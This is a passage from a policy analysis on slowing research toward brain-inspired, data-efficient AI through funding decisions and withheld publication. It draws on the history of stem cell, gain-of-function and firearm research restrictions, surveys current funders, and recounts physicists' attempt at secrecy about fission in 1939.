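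The rule was easy to understand, because a cell line either existed on that date or didn't, but complying with it was expensive. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* describes how researchers who wanted to use newer lines had to set up a separate laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who studied how embryonic stem cells become brain cells, told the magazine he was limiting his effort in the field.

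Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting citations. They traced the later papers that cited 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells, which the NIH had identified as seminal. For comparison, they did the same with 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes that American scientists had also pioneered in 1998 and that the Bush rule didn't cover. If American work fell behind foreign work in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the likely cause was American stem cell policy.

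American follow-on research on stem cells was 35% to 40% below the expected level. The gap was about 59% in 2002 and 2003, averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, and was no longer detectable by 2007. At the top 25 American universities, the shortfall averaged about 33% and had nearly closed by 2004. At other American institutions, it was 46% and closed only partly. Papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 but not afterwards.

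American work was already 51% behind in 2001, but the announcement that August can explain little of the gap because a paper usually appears six months to a year after a project starts. Furman and colleagues attribute the gap to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, when the new administration put pending applications on hold. They accept that they cannot fully separate the effect of the rule from the effect of uncertainty about what it would be.

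Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant effect of the funding restrictions on the total amount of American research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. Scientists based in the United States contributed to 34% of them, compared with 31% of papers on other stem cells and 34% of those on RNA interference.

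The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Scientists published only 42 papers on these cells in the five years after Thomson's paper, so the years with the largest decline have little effect on a total that runs to 2010. The restriction set American scientists back while the field was small, and they then caught up.

#### Where the money and the work went

Private donors responded first. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million in donations by 2006. In November 2004 California's voters approved Proposition 71, which authorised the state to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research over about ten years. That is around $300 million a year, compared with the $24 million the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2005. But lawsuits stopped California from selling the bonds until 2007, so most of its money arrived after the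 recovery had begun.

State money also changed where Americans did the research. Vakili and colleagues found that after about 2007 the number of papers rose steeply in states that had started funding early and fell in states that never did. California produced 30% of the American papers and Massachusetts 12%. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argued that the restriction had increased total funding by provoking states, companies and philanthropists to pay for the research. California's vote makes that believable, since its voters would have had much less reason to borrow $3 billion if the federal government had been paying.

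Some work also moved abroad. Vakili and colleagues sorted countries by how strictly they regulated research on human embryos. Countries with flexible rules, such as Britain, Israel and Singapore, produced 54% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but only 43% of those on other stem cells in the same years. For countries with strict rules, such as Germany and Japan, the shares were 11% and 28%. American stem cell scientists worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in strict ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields. Interviewees in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance had given their countries an opportunity.

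The restriction had a more lasting effect on the work it targeted. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study which found that American scientists' work on creating new cell lines fell by about 6% relative to their other work on these cells. That is a small reduction for a rule that barred federal money from such work for more than seven years.

Furman and colleagues found that American follow-on research fell short by 51% in 2001, 59% in each of the next two years and 29% in each of the four after that, which adds up to almost three years of American work. Americans wrote about a third of the world's papers, so the world lost roughly one year of work. The real loss was probably smaller, because the shortfalls are measured against other countries, some of which sped up in response.

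President Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009. The NIH authorised about $20 million for the field that year and approved the first new stem cell lines in December. Opponents sued, and in 2010 a judge briefly stopped the funding. *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research* (Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick, 2012) still called for larger and steadier funding three years after the restriction ended.

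By then scientists also had a substitute for embryonic stem cells. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's team in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones, and a year later his team and Thomson's did the same with human cells. The restrictions on embryo research gave scientists a reason to look for such a method, though nobody knows how much sooner they found it as a result. Slowing one route to an efficient learning algorithm would probably lead researchers to look for others too.

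### Gain-of-function virology, 2014 to 2026

Scientists who make pathogens more dangerous in gain-of-function research hope to prepare vaccines and learn which natural strains to watch. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape. In October 2014, the White House paused new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals, and asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause followed several accidents at federal laboratories and a dispute in 2011 and 2012 over publishing bird flu experiments.

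Francis Collins, the NIH's director at the time, said that 21 projects stopped. The agency later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so scientists who wanted to test treatments had to either adapt the virus to infect mice or alter the mice so they could catch it. A rule against making viruses more dangerous to mammals could therefore prevent scientists from testing treatments.

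The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. After that, a panel in the health department had to review proposals for experiments that might make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous, but only a handful of projects reached it. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy that divided risky research into two categories and gave universities a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order giving officials 120 days to replace it.

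The order also had immediate effects. According to a notice quoted by the University of Maine, the NIH would end support for dangerous gain-of-function work in countries of concern and suspend all other such work until there was a new policy. In July 2025, news outlets reported that dozens of studies had been suspended, many of them on tuberculosis. The new policy was due in early September. Reason (2025) reported that month that there was still no policy and that there were signs the NIH was still funding risky virology.

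The replacement came out in July 2026, almost eleven months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that seek any of seven outcomes, or have a substantial risk of producing them, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. If an experiment might produce one of these outcomes, an independent panel must review it before an agency can fund it. Scientists who break the rules, or their universities, can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

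According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy applies to research based on its possible consequences. The government will therefore catch some dangerous work that a list would miss. But predicting consequences takes more judgement than checking a list, so the policy will also worry many people whose work is harmless. The American Society for Microbiology complained that the categories were broad and would weaken the country's response to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

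On 28 July 2026, the NIH told scientists in a notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, that flagged projects would stay paused until it issued detailed guidance. The guidance was due in mid-November 2026, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. A study suspended in June 2025 would therefore have waited about 17 months even if the NIH had met its deadline.

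#### Research lost and risk avoided

No study of these pauses is as careful as the studies of the stem cell restrictions. The evidence of lost research is mostly a count of stopped projects and testimony from the scientists who ran them. *The Fauci factor* (Wain-Hobson, 2026), an essay for a group that campaigns against this research, argues that little of value was at stake because virologists have never predicted a pandemic. It also says that nobody weighed the risks against the supposed benefits, and that a report commissioned after the bird flu controversy began dealt mainly with biological risks. Critics of the essay can answer that treatments and vaccines matter as well as predictions, and the NIH's exemptions for MERS support that answer.

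The evidence on avoided risk is even weaker, because nobody can observe an accident that didn't happen. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory doing the riskiest experiments has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance each year of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who ran one of the disputed bird flu experiments, replied that such an accident should happen less than once in 33 billion years. If the eleven projects without an exemption stopped for three years, and each counts as one such laboratory, Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate implies that the pause removed a 0.3% to 3% chance of a pandemic, which would justify losing a great deal of research. Fouchier's estimate implies that it removed a chance of about one in a billion.

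It is also unclear how much work moved to other funding. In 2022 Boston University scientists attached the spike protein of the Omicron variant to an older strain of the COVID virus. The university said it had paid for the experiments itself and hadn't needed the NIH's clearance. The 2026 policy partly closes this gap by requiring universities that receive federal life sciences money to report any such work that others pay for. Universities and companies that take no federal money are only strongly encouraged to follow similar procedures, and warned that refusing may count against them later.

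The US government can also restrain foreign scientists whom it funds. Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands had American funding, so US decisions mattered there. But a laboratory that has lost its American grant because it is in a country of concern has less reason to follow American rules.

### Firearm injuries, 1996 to 2019

In 1993 Arthur Kellermann and colleagues reported that people who kept a gun at home were nearly three times as likely to be killed there as similar people who didn't. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had funded the study. The National Rifle Association, which lobbies for gun owners, accused the agency of campaigning against guns. In 1996 Congress added the Dickey Amendment to the CDC's budget. It barred the agency from using its injury prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control".

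The amendment did not forbid research on firearms. But Congress also cut $2.6 million from the CDC's budget, exactly what the agency had spent on firearm injuries the year before, and then restored the money for work on brain injuries. Officials took this as a warning. An epidemiologist could count shootings without advocating anything, but nobody knew whether a finding that guns in the home are dangerous would count as promoting gun control. If the agency misjudged this, it could have lost much more than $2.6 million.

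Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a campaign group, calculated that the CDC's spending on firearm research fell by 96%, to about $100,000 a year by 2012. Garen Wintemute, an emergency physician who continued his research partly with his own money, thought no more than a dozen experienced researchers remained. In 2011 the New York Times reported that the CDC asked scientists it funded to warn it before they published anything about firearms, and that it passed the studies to the National Rifle Association as a courtesy.

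David Stark and Nigam Shah (2017) estimated how much research there would be on firearm deaths if funders treated them like other leading causes of death. Between 2004 and 2015, the subject received about $22 million in federal funding, or 1.6% of the predicted $1.4 billion, and scientists published about 4.5% of the predicted number of papers.

The amendment doesn't explain all of that gap. The NIH made only about three major grants on firearm injuries in the four decades before Congress extended the wording to it in the 2012 budget. Funders already had little interest in the subject, and the amendment also made it risky to fund.

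Clarifying the rule was not enough to restore the research. In January 2013, after the Sandy Hook school shooting, President Obama told the CDC that research was not advocacy and should resume. Congress provided no money, and the agency did very little. In 2018 Congress stated that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence, but it did not provide money until December 2019, when it split $25 million between the CDC and the NIH. Dickey had changed his mind by 2012, when he and Mark Rosenberg, who had run the CDC's injury centre in 1996, wrote that the research should go ahead.

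Other funding for gun research came late and in small amounts. California opened a $5 million research centre under Wintemute in 2017, and a foundation pledged $20 million for a national programme in 2018. Foreign scientists could not easily take over the work, because it concerned American homes, laws and guns.

### What the cases predict for ideas and code

| | Stem cells | Gain-of-function | Firearm injuries |
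|---|---|---|---|
| **Clarity of the rule** | High: a date decided which cells qualified | Moderate: depends on what experts expect an experiment to do | Low: nobody knew what counted as promotion |
| **Private and state money** | Plentiful after a few years | Little | Little until about 2017 |
| **Foreign capacity** | Strong and growing | Present, but nobody has measured a shift | Hardly relevant |
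| **Duration** | Over seven years | Three years, then again from 2025 | About 23 years |
| **Effect on research** | Large fall, mostly recovered within six years | Dozens of projects stopped; total loss unknown | Near collapse |

A funding restriction would affect two parts of research on brain-like learning differently. Experiments on synapses need animals, expensive microscopes and, in the United States, usually NIH money, while turning a published result into a learning algorithm needs a programmer and a computer.

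The Bush rule worked as well as it did because a cell line is a physical object with a date of origin. But if a scientist reads about a new synaptic rule at work and tests it on a laptop at home, no auditor can establish which grant paid for the idea. Private funders also would not take years to arrive. Flourish, a start-up modelling AI on the brain, reportedly raised $500 million in one round, about twenty times what the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2005. A restriction on writing algorithms would probably cause a shorter and shallower dip in research than the stem cell rule did.

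For the experiments, the stem cell record is a better guide. An American restriction might set back the relevant neuroscience worldwide by about one year, as the Bush rule roughly did for stem cell research. In the earlier two-route model, neuroscience finds the algorithm at a rate of 0.02 per year and machine learning at 0.06. Losing one year of neuroscience lowers the chance of discovery within ten years from 55% to 54%, or to 52% if the two rates are swapped. Most of the loss would fall on universities outside the top 25, which have the fewest rich donors.

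Experience with gain-of-function research suggests that restrictions on brain-inspired AI research would be hard to write. Virologists disagree about how likely an experiment is to make a virus more transmissible, but they know what transmissibility is and can measure it in ferrets. Nobody can tell whether a synaptic rule would make learning efficient until someone has built a system with it, so officials would have to guess which research to restrict. They would probably revise their definition every few years, as they have with viruses, and grant exemptions whenever it covered medical research.

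The 2026 policy also exempts purely computational work, including software that designs new pathogens, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The government can still intervene later, because a designed virus is harmless until somebody makes it, and the policy applies to any proposal to make one. A learning algorithm has no comparable laboratory stage. Its only physical step is training a system on chips, and an efficient algorithm would need so little computation that the government could miss it.

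The government could still ask universities to report privately funded work on learning rules, as they must now do for work on dangerous pathogens. That would stop professors from changing funders to avoid the restrictions, but it wouldn't cover companies that have no federal grants.

The Dickey Amendment is the only one of the three restrictions that suppressed a field for decades, but supporters of delay who copied its vagueness would mostly frighten scientists who depend on the NIH. For example, Congress could forbid the NIH to fund research that "promotes artificial general intelligence" and leave officials to worry about what that meant. A team studying how dementia damages synapses would then have more to fear than engineers at AI companies, who have no grants to lose.

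A vague rule could also do the most damage to the research that supporters of delay especially want. Like firearm research in 1996, the study of how the brain produces sympathy and other social instincts has few specialists and little private money. If an NIH official cancelled grants in this field because they sounded like AI research, rebuilding it could take many years, while companies kept working on the learning algorithm.

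## Who pays for brain-inspired AI and what funders could change

A funder can slow only the research it pays for, and nobody tracks total spending on brain-inspired AI. Governments record most of the money as neuroscience funding, and companies announce how much they raise but not how much they spend. The available figures therefore mix budgets, grants and investments, and give only rough proportions.

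### Public money

The largest public programme is the BRAIN Initiative, which ten NIH institutes run together. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, Congress votes it a base allocation every year, and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added sums fixed in advance. The Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) gives the latest figures.

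| Fiscal year | Base ($ million) | Cures Act ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

Cures Act money for the BRAIN Initiative stops after 2026. According to House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the House's bill for 2027 contains none. If the base stayed at $234 million, the initiative would lose 45% of its budget. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations have asked for $468 million. Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026) reports that Congress has until 11 December to decide or postpone again. Many Democrats would rather wait until they take control of both chambers in the new year.

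The rise in funding in 2026 may not support more research. NIH now pays for several years of many grants up front, which uses up each year's money faster. The Transmitter reports that this contributed to a 37% fall in the number of new neuroscience grants in 2025.

The NIH BRAIN Initiative spends very little of its budget on building AI. Most of the money goes to brain maps, recording tools and catalogues of cell types. *Bridging Brains and AI*, its account of a workshop that drew nearly 2,000 people, calls understanding why brains are so efficient an important goal for NeuroAI but gives no budget for it. The programme also shares its data. NIMH's *Data Archives for the BRAIN Initiative* counts eight archives holding nearly 14 petabytes, which outside researchers can analyse, including those at companies looking for a learning rule.

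The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for computer science and engineering as well as biology, so it's closer to the subject. *Congress Preserves $48.7B for NIH, Rejecting Administration's 40% Cut Proposal* (Cummings, 2026) puts the NSF's 2026 budget at $8.75 billion, but the agency has no budget line for brain-inspired AI. One identifiable piece of its spending is $20 million over five years from 2023 for an institute for artificial and natural intelligence at Columbia University. The agency's budget may shrink, as the newsletter *Appropriations Update* reports that the House approved $7 billion for 2027, a fifth less. The Transmitter's *Future unclear for U.S. federal funding of cognitive science* (2026) found that the NSF had issued no new calls for proposals from its social and behavioural directorate and had not replaced the programme officers who left.

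In Europe, the Human Brain Project spent about €600 million between 2013 and 2023. Its successor, EBRAINS, has €38 million from the European Commission for 2024 to 2026 to run shared data and computing services. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a programme of about £42 million to make training AI a thousand times cheaper. It funds new hardware rather than new learning rules, but success would weaken limits on chips much as a more efficient learning rule would.

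### Flourish and its competitors

Flourish, a New York company, wants to find the brain's core algorithm. Wired reported on 4 June 2026 that it had raised $500 million, more than Congress gave the BRAIN Initiative for the year. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of that report, Jeff Bezos provided about a fifth of the money. Other investors included Alphabet's venture fund GV, Lux Capital and the healthcare fund Catalio.

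Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon founded the company in 2025. Reardon helped create Internet Explorer, then became a neuroscientist and co-founded CTRL-Labs, which Meta bought in 2019. CTRL-Labs' technology is now in a wristband that lets people control smart glasses with hand gestures. Reardon has turned neuroscience into a product before, though reading a person's signals is much easier than discovering how a cortex learns.

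Flourish plans to run an in-house neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small vertical groups of neurons that many neuroscientists think are repeated units of the cortex. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it wants to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices, and it is in talks with a chipmaker about a processor to run the model.

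Flourish says that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy to process information as a human brain, and it hopes to cut that energy use by more than a factor of ten. The comparison is about right for power, since an H100 draws 700 watts and a brain about 20. But lower power wouldn't by itself let anyone train a model on less data or with fewer operations. Flourish also aims to build a model that keeps learning on a pocket device and a memory system that it says will reduce the data needed for training. Those two aims matter more to regulators.

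There are good reasons to be sceptical. IARPA spent about ten years on MICrONS with much the same aim and got an excellent map of mouse cortex but no learning rule. Some researchers also doubt that the column is the right thing to study. In a 2005 review, Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams called the cortical column "a structure without a function". Flourish has some advantages over MICrONS, including engineers who can test an idea the day a neuroscientist has it. Still, investors paid for a chance of success, and most of them could expect failure even at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

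Flapping Airplanes is trying to build AI that learns from less data without running a laboratory. Ben Spector, Asher Spector and Aidan Smith launched the company in January 2026 with a reported $180 million from investors including GV, Alphabet's venture fund, which therefore has a stake in both this approach and the laboratory-based one. The founders treat the brain as proof that a machine could learn from far less data, but they don't intend to copy it. Even if neuroscience funders stopped all their funding, the company would be little affected.

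Among philanthropies, the Astera Institute matters most here. It set up Astera Neuro under the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, with funding that Benson-Tilsen describes as similar in scale to Flourish's. Astera strongly advocates open science, so it would probably publish whatever it found. It has also funded Byrnes's research on making brain-like AI safe. Harvard's Kempner Institute studies natural and artificial intelligence together, with $500 million over 15 years from Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan.

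### How much of the work funders could influence

The last column of this table is a guess. It assumes that a tenth of the BRAIN and EBRAINS money, and all of the other money, goes to research that might reveal an efficient learning algorithm. It also assumes that Astera Neuro has $500 million for ten years and that both companies take five years to spend what they raised.

| Funder | Amount and period | Goal | Results published? | Relevant money per year |
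|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRAIN Initiative | $429 million, fiscal 2026 | Tools for studying brain circuits | Yes, with open data | $43 million |
| NSF institute at Columbia | $20 million, five years from 2023 | Links between brains and AI | Yes | $4 million |
| EBRAINS | €38 million, 2024–2026 | Shared data and computing | Yes | $1 million |
| Kempner Institute | $500 million, 15 years | Principles common to brains and AI | Yes | $33 million |
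| Astera Neuro | Similar to Flourish | How brains produce intelligence | Probably | $50 million |
| Flourish | $500 million, raised by June 2026 | The brain's core algorithm | Probably not the main results | $100 million |
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million, raised by January 2026 | AI that learns from less data | Probably in part | $36 million |

Public funders and philanthropies account for $131 million of the $267 million, or 49%. If only 2% of the BRAIN money and half of the philanthropic money are relevant, their share falls to 29%. If a quarter of the BRAIN money is relevant, it rises to 59%. The table leaves out most NSF funding, national funders in Europe and all Chinese programmes.

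It also leaves out the large AI companies, which matter more than any of those. They don't publish what they spend on making models learn from less data. If together they spent $1 billion a year on this, public funders and philanthropies would control about 10% of the total. Those funders could therefore have a large effect on the neuroscience route to the algorithm but only a small one on the machine-learning route, which is probably the more likely of the two.

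### Paying for work on drives and reward functions

The least intrusive option is to fund more of the research that would make brain-like AI safer. A philanthropy's board can decide to do this on its own. NIH officials can write a call for proposals. Several BRAIN programmes already suit the purpose, including one on how the brain controls behaviour and another that makes tools for reaching particular cell types.

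A new BRAIN programme on circuits offers each team of three to six investigators about $1 million a year, according to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). At that rate, ten teams studying social drives would cost about $10 million a year, or 2.3% of the 2026 BRAIN budget.

Byrnes cites a tally that puts worldwide spending on AI safety, including company safety teams, at about $150 million a year up to 2024. He thinks almost all of it goes to language models and governance, and that technical work unrelated to language models probably gets well under 1%. That would be less than $1.5 million a year, enough for fewer than six researchers at $250,000 each.

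Whether the estimate is right depends on which research is included. In 2024 ARIA announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. Even spread over five years, that is about $15 million a year, a tenth of the total Byrnes cites. He mentions research of this type as at least vaguely related to his own, though its supporters also expect to use language models to write the proofs. If the category includes only work on AI that learns as brains do, he is probably right, because very few people do that work full-time. NIH also pays laboratories to study the hypothalamus for medical reasons, but that money isn't counted as AI safety funding. Hardly anyone pays for the work of turning those experiments into a reward function.

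Funders could easily end up paying for poor compromises. Byrnes tried early on to find projects that would both help AI safety and satisfy a conventional funder, and he found the compromise much worse than he had been warned. He now thinks that blogging in his spare time, with a full-time job and two young children, was more useful than working all day on the best compromise project would have been. An existing mouse study with a paragraph about AI added to its grant application would be that kind of compromise. Short deadlines encourage such applications, and scientists had 38 days to apply for the BRAIN circuits programme. A better call for proposals would give them longer and require each team to include someone who can write the function of the circuit being studied as code.

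The research can also be justified on medical grounds. In *From Discovery to Hope*, Montojo (2026) describes a small study of people with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Nanthia Suthana's team identified activity in the amygdala that accompanied fear and traumatic memories, then programmed implants to respond to it with stimulation. Research on human social instincts most lacks recordings like these, which come from people rather than mice. Engineers may be interested as well. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous and colleagues suggest that giving machines something like pain and pleasure could be a basis for artificial emotions. If that interest spread, funding for research on drives would also speed up AI, especially if teams shifted to studying curiosity and other drives that help a system learn.

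### Asking applicants to address risk

Funders could require applicants to explain whether their results might make AI much cheaper to train, and what they would do if so. NIH could add the question to its forms, and the BRAIN Initiative's neuroethics working group could draft it. This would add perhaps a page to each application and a few minutes to each reviewer's work on it.

Stanford University has tried something similar, making some AI grants conditional on a statement of the project's risks to society, which a panel then discussed with the researchers. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that the panel had reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers they surveyed, 58% felt that the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. These were volunteers at one university judging their own behaviour, so the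 58% is probably too high. If NIH, which handles tens of thousands of applications a year, required such statements, many applicants would paste in a standard paragraph.

The statements could also do harm. Honest answers, collected in one file, would show anyone who wanted to build the algorithm which findings were most useful, and politicians might use them for other purposes. Mondaq's *Topline Turmoil And Big Changes To OMB's Uniform Guidance* describes a rule proposed by the White House budget office under which senior political appointees would review grants before agencies issue them. Congress has blocked the rule until at least 11 December, and Education Week notes that the Senate's bill doesn't appear to extend the block. If the rule takes effect, an applicant who admits that her work on synapses might affect AI would give an appointee a reason to cancel it. After what happened to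 firearm research, many applicants would prefer to say nothing. Philanthropies could ask the question with much less danger.

### Moving money from learning rules to disease

NIH institute heads have gained some freedom to move money. The Scientist's *Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* explains that a new policy ended paylines, the score cutoffs that many institutes used to decide which applications to fund. An institute can now more easily pass over a high-scoring study of cortical learning for a lower-scoring one on dementia, without announcing a ban.

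Patients would gain only a little from moving the relevant BRAIN money. Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH director testifies on staff turnover, funding cuts before Senate committee* reports Senator Tammy Baldwin's complaint that up-front payments tied up $2.5 billion that could have funded more than 2,000 additional grants, which works out to at most $1.25 million each. At that price, all $43 million would pay for about 34 grants. The National Institute on Aging, which funds most Alzheimer's research, alone made 438 fewer new grants in 2025. In exchange, science would lose basic research that might lead to treatments nobody has thought of yet.

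The move might not stop the research. NIH's disease institutes helped pay for the project behind the 2025 finding that different parts of one neuron follow different learning rules. With more money, those institutes could fund more experiments like it.

Congress may soon enact a crude version of this policy unintentionally. If the BRAIN Initiative lost $195 million and spread the cut evenly, research on learning would lose about $20 million. The other $175 million or so would come from everything else, including the brain maps and cell tools that Byrnes wants for studying innate drives, so someone who wants to delay the algorithm shouldn't welcome the cut.

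### Declining some projects

A funder could refuse any project whose stated aim is to turn a biological learning rule into a working AI system. Philanthropies could do this immediately, and it would matter most at Astera and the Kempner Institute, which together supply $83 million of the $131 million in the estimate. Their directors would be giving up much of the reason those programmes exist, so they would need to be convinced that the danger is real. At NIH the policy would affect few grants, because the agency mostly pays for experiments rather than for building AI.

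The main danger is that scientists who lose funding would move to companies. If a share q of them move, and each gets k times as much done there towards a usable algorithm, the refusal removes only 1 − qk of the work it targets. If a quarter move and work twice as fast, half of the work survives. If a third move and work three times as fast, the refusal removes none of it. A high k is plausible at a firm like Flourish, where scientists would have microscopes and engineers and wouldn't have to write grant applications. Because 37% fewer neuroscience grants were awarded in 2025, some scientists must already be looking for such jobs.

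Supporters of delay might take some comfort from a company's secrecy, but safety researchers could not study the algorithm, and regulators might first hear of it when the product went on sale.

A funder could lose fewer researchers by funding them to do other work. The study of social drives badly needs people with a talent for algorithms. A foundation that turned down a team's proposal on cortical learning could offer the team the same money, for the same number of years, to work out what makes the hypothalamus issue a reward. Some would refuse and join Flourish anyway, but a five-year grant would give researchers more reason to stay in a university than a rejection alone.

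## Withholding results and agreements among researchers

Whatever funders do, somebody may still find an efficient learning rule and can choose not to publish it. Keeping quiet takes little effort and needs no law, but the delay lasts only until someone else finds the rule or hears about it from a person who knows.

### How long a secret lasts

If rivals would find the result at a combined rate of r per year and insiders would leak it at a rate of l per year, withholding it delays everyone else by an average of 1/(r + l) years. In a made-up example, ten rival groups each have a 5% chance per year of finding it, so r is about 0.5 and the average delay is two years if nobody leaks it. If thirty people know the result and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, l is 0.3 and the delay falls to fifteen months. With only one rival group and five people who know, the delay is ten years.

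In the earlier two-route model, the whole world finds the algorithm at a rate of 0.08 a year, so a perfectly kept secret would last more than twelve years on average. That estimate is probably far too high. A discovery often comes within reach of several groups at once, when the last missing piece appears, so one group's success is evidence that others are close.

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, and Robert Merton and Elinor Barber later studied 264. These lists show that repeated discovery is common, but not what share of discoveries is made more than once. Backpropagation was also discovered repeatedly. In the mid-1980s, well over a decade after Linnainmaa published his version, Yann LeCun and David Parker each worked out their own, at about the same time as Rumelhart's group.

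Cases in which somebody kept a result secret, or tried to, are a better guide to the length of the delay.

| Result | First found | Found again elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting uranium releases neutrons | Paris, March 1939 | New York, March 1939 | Weeks at most |
| A reactor could make a new bomb material | Princeton, May 1940 | Germany, July 1940 | Two months |
| GPT-2, a language model | OpenAI, February 2019 | Brown University, August 2019 | Six months |
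| A way to agree on a secret key over an open line | GCHQ, 1974 | Stanford, 1976 | Two years |
| The RSA method of encryption | GCHQ, 1973 | MIT, 1977 | Four years |

The two codes are most like a learning algorithm, because each is a short piece of mathematics that needs no special equipment. GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, kept both secret until 1997, by which time the rediscovered versions were protecting traffic on the internet. Few academics worked on codes in the early 1970s, and many more people are looking for a better learning algorithm now, so two to four years looks like a generous estimate of how long one could be kept secret.

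### Whether publication would help attackers or defenders

Delay is worthwhile only if other people would do more harm than good with the result. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) judge this by asking whether attackers and defenders would each get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. They also ask whether a good defence exists and how easily it can spread.

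Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders, because programmers can write a fix in weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and he knew of no complete remedy except to stop using master keys. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge helps defenders even less, because it doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

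Publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a result but couldn't have discovered it. The zone includes more capable people if only a few of the world's best scientists could make the discovery, and less capable people if using it takes little skill. An efficient learning rule might be hard to think of and easy to run, which would widen the zone at both ends.

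Scientists sometimes compromise by publishing the idea and holding back the code. That mostly hinders people with little skill, because experts can rebuild the code from the paper. If the learning rule fits on one page, withholding the code would hinder hardly anyone with access to an AI coding agent.

Some defenders would gain from publication. Safety researchers need to know how a system learns before they can work out how to give it acceptable motives, and most of them would be unlikely to find the algorithm themselves. But a government whose compute limits had stopped working would have no equivalent of a software update to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe mainly analyse deliberate misuse, though they think their method also applies to people who cause harm through carelessness, which is closer to Byrnes's worry. In either case, publishing a learning algorithm seems to favour attackers, at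 least until defenders have had time to study it. Their framework leaves out the other benefits of publication, which would be large for an algorithm that makes AI cheap.

A discoverer could therefore show the rule to safety researchers first, though each new reader adds some risk of a leak. With ten rival groups and thirty people who already know the rule, telling twenty more would shorten the average delay from fifteen months to twelve. That looks worthwhile if the twenty make good use of those twelve months.

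Researchers often excuse publication by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reasoning and suggest that researchers instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Such a rule works only if the whole field follows it, which nuclear physicists found hard to arrange in 1939.

### Fission research, 1939 and 1940

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases energy. If it also releases two or more neutrons, these can split other atoms, and the chain reaction could drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs from letters and interviews how Szilard tried to keep research on them secret.

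In February 1939, soon after news of fission reached New York, Szilard warned Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. When he raised the idea with Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, Fermi replied, "Nuts!" By mid-March the Paris and Columbia groups had each found that fission releases neutrons. Joliot's group published its results. At Columbia, Szilard and Edward Teller argued for withholding theirs, and Fermi, who thought publication was basic to scientific morality, agreed to go along with the majority. He asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers.

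On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

Many people agreed. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft pledged support in Britain, and a laboratory in Washington promised to withhold its future results. The editor of the *Physical Review* joined in. Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was feasible or that the secret could be kept, but he went along with the attempt.

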